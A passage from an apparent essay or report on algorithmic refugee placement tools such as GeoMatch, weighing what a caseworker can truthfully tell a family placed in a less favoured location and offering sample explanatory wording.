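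Alajak and colleagues go further, recommending that COA seriously reconsider using GeoMatch and that such tools serve at most as voluntary guidance, with a full explanation. Refugees would see the forecasts and decide how much weight to give them. This would solve the problem of honesty, since nobody would have to justify a placement that benefits other people. But all three families in the example would probably ask for A, and someone would still have to decide who gets its only place.

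### What a caseworker can truthfully say

In case 1, the couple scores higher in A, so the most tempting explanation, "B gives you the best chance of finding work", is untrue. "A is full" is misleading, because A has a place and the agency is giving it to someone else. "The computer decided" is wrong if the caseworker can change the placement. If the caseworker can't, or never does, the agency may have a problem under Article 22.

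A caseworker may hesitate to tell a couple that they might do better somewhere else, because the couple can't do anything about it and the news may sour their first months in B. But the couple may well find out from other refugees, and they would then have a reason to doubt everything else the agency told them. An honest account also invites them to supply facts that the program lacks. Nobody appears to have tested how refugees react to such an explanation, so an agency should try the wording with former clients first.

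The statement below is suggested wording for case 1, based on the invented figures on its card. The caseworker would read it to the family through an interpreter before the decision is final, and leave a written translation.

> We are thinking of placing you in B. A computer program suggested it, and I can change it. The program compared you with refugees who came before you, using facts such as your age, education, English and work experience. It estimates that your chances of finding a job soon may be a little better in A than in B, but the difference is uncertain. A has only one place left, and the program suggests keeping it for another family because going somewhere else would probably hurt their chances more than yours. The program has no information about how serious an illness is, whether you have friends or relatives nearby, or what you want. Is there anything about B that would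 make it hard or unsafe for you to live there? Do you have family, a doctor or a job offer somewhere else? I will write down what you tell me and take it into account. If we still choose B, you will get the reasons in writing, along with what you can do if you disagree.

The wording has to change with the facts. If the agency is keeping the place for people who haven't arrived yet, the caseworker should replace "another family" with "families we expect later this year", which the couple may find harder to accept. If the reason was a backlog in A, the caseworker should mention that instead. The statement should include the offer to change the placement only if the speaker has the authority to change it. A Dutch interviewer would have to say, "I can suggest other regions, but a colleague will decide."
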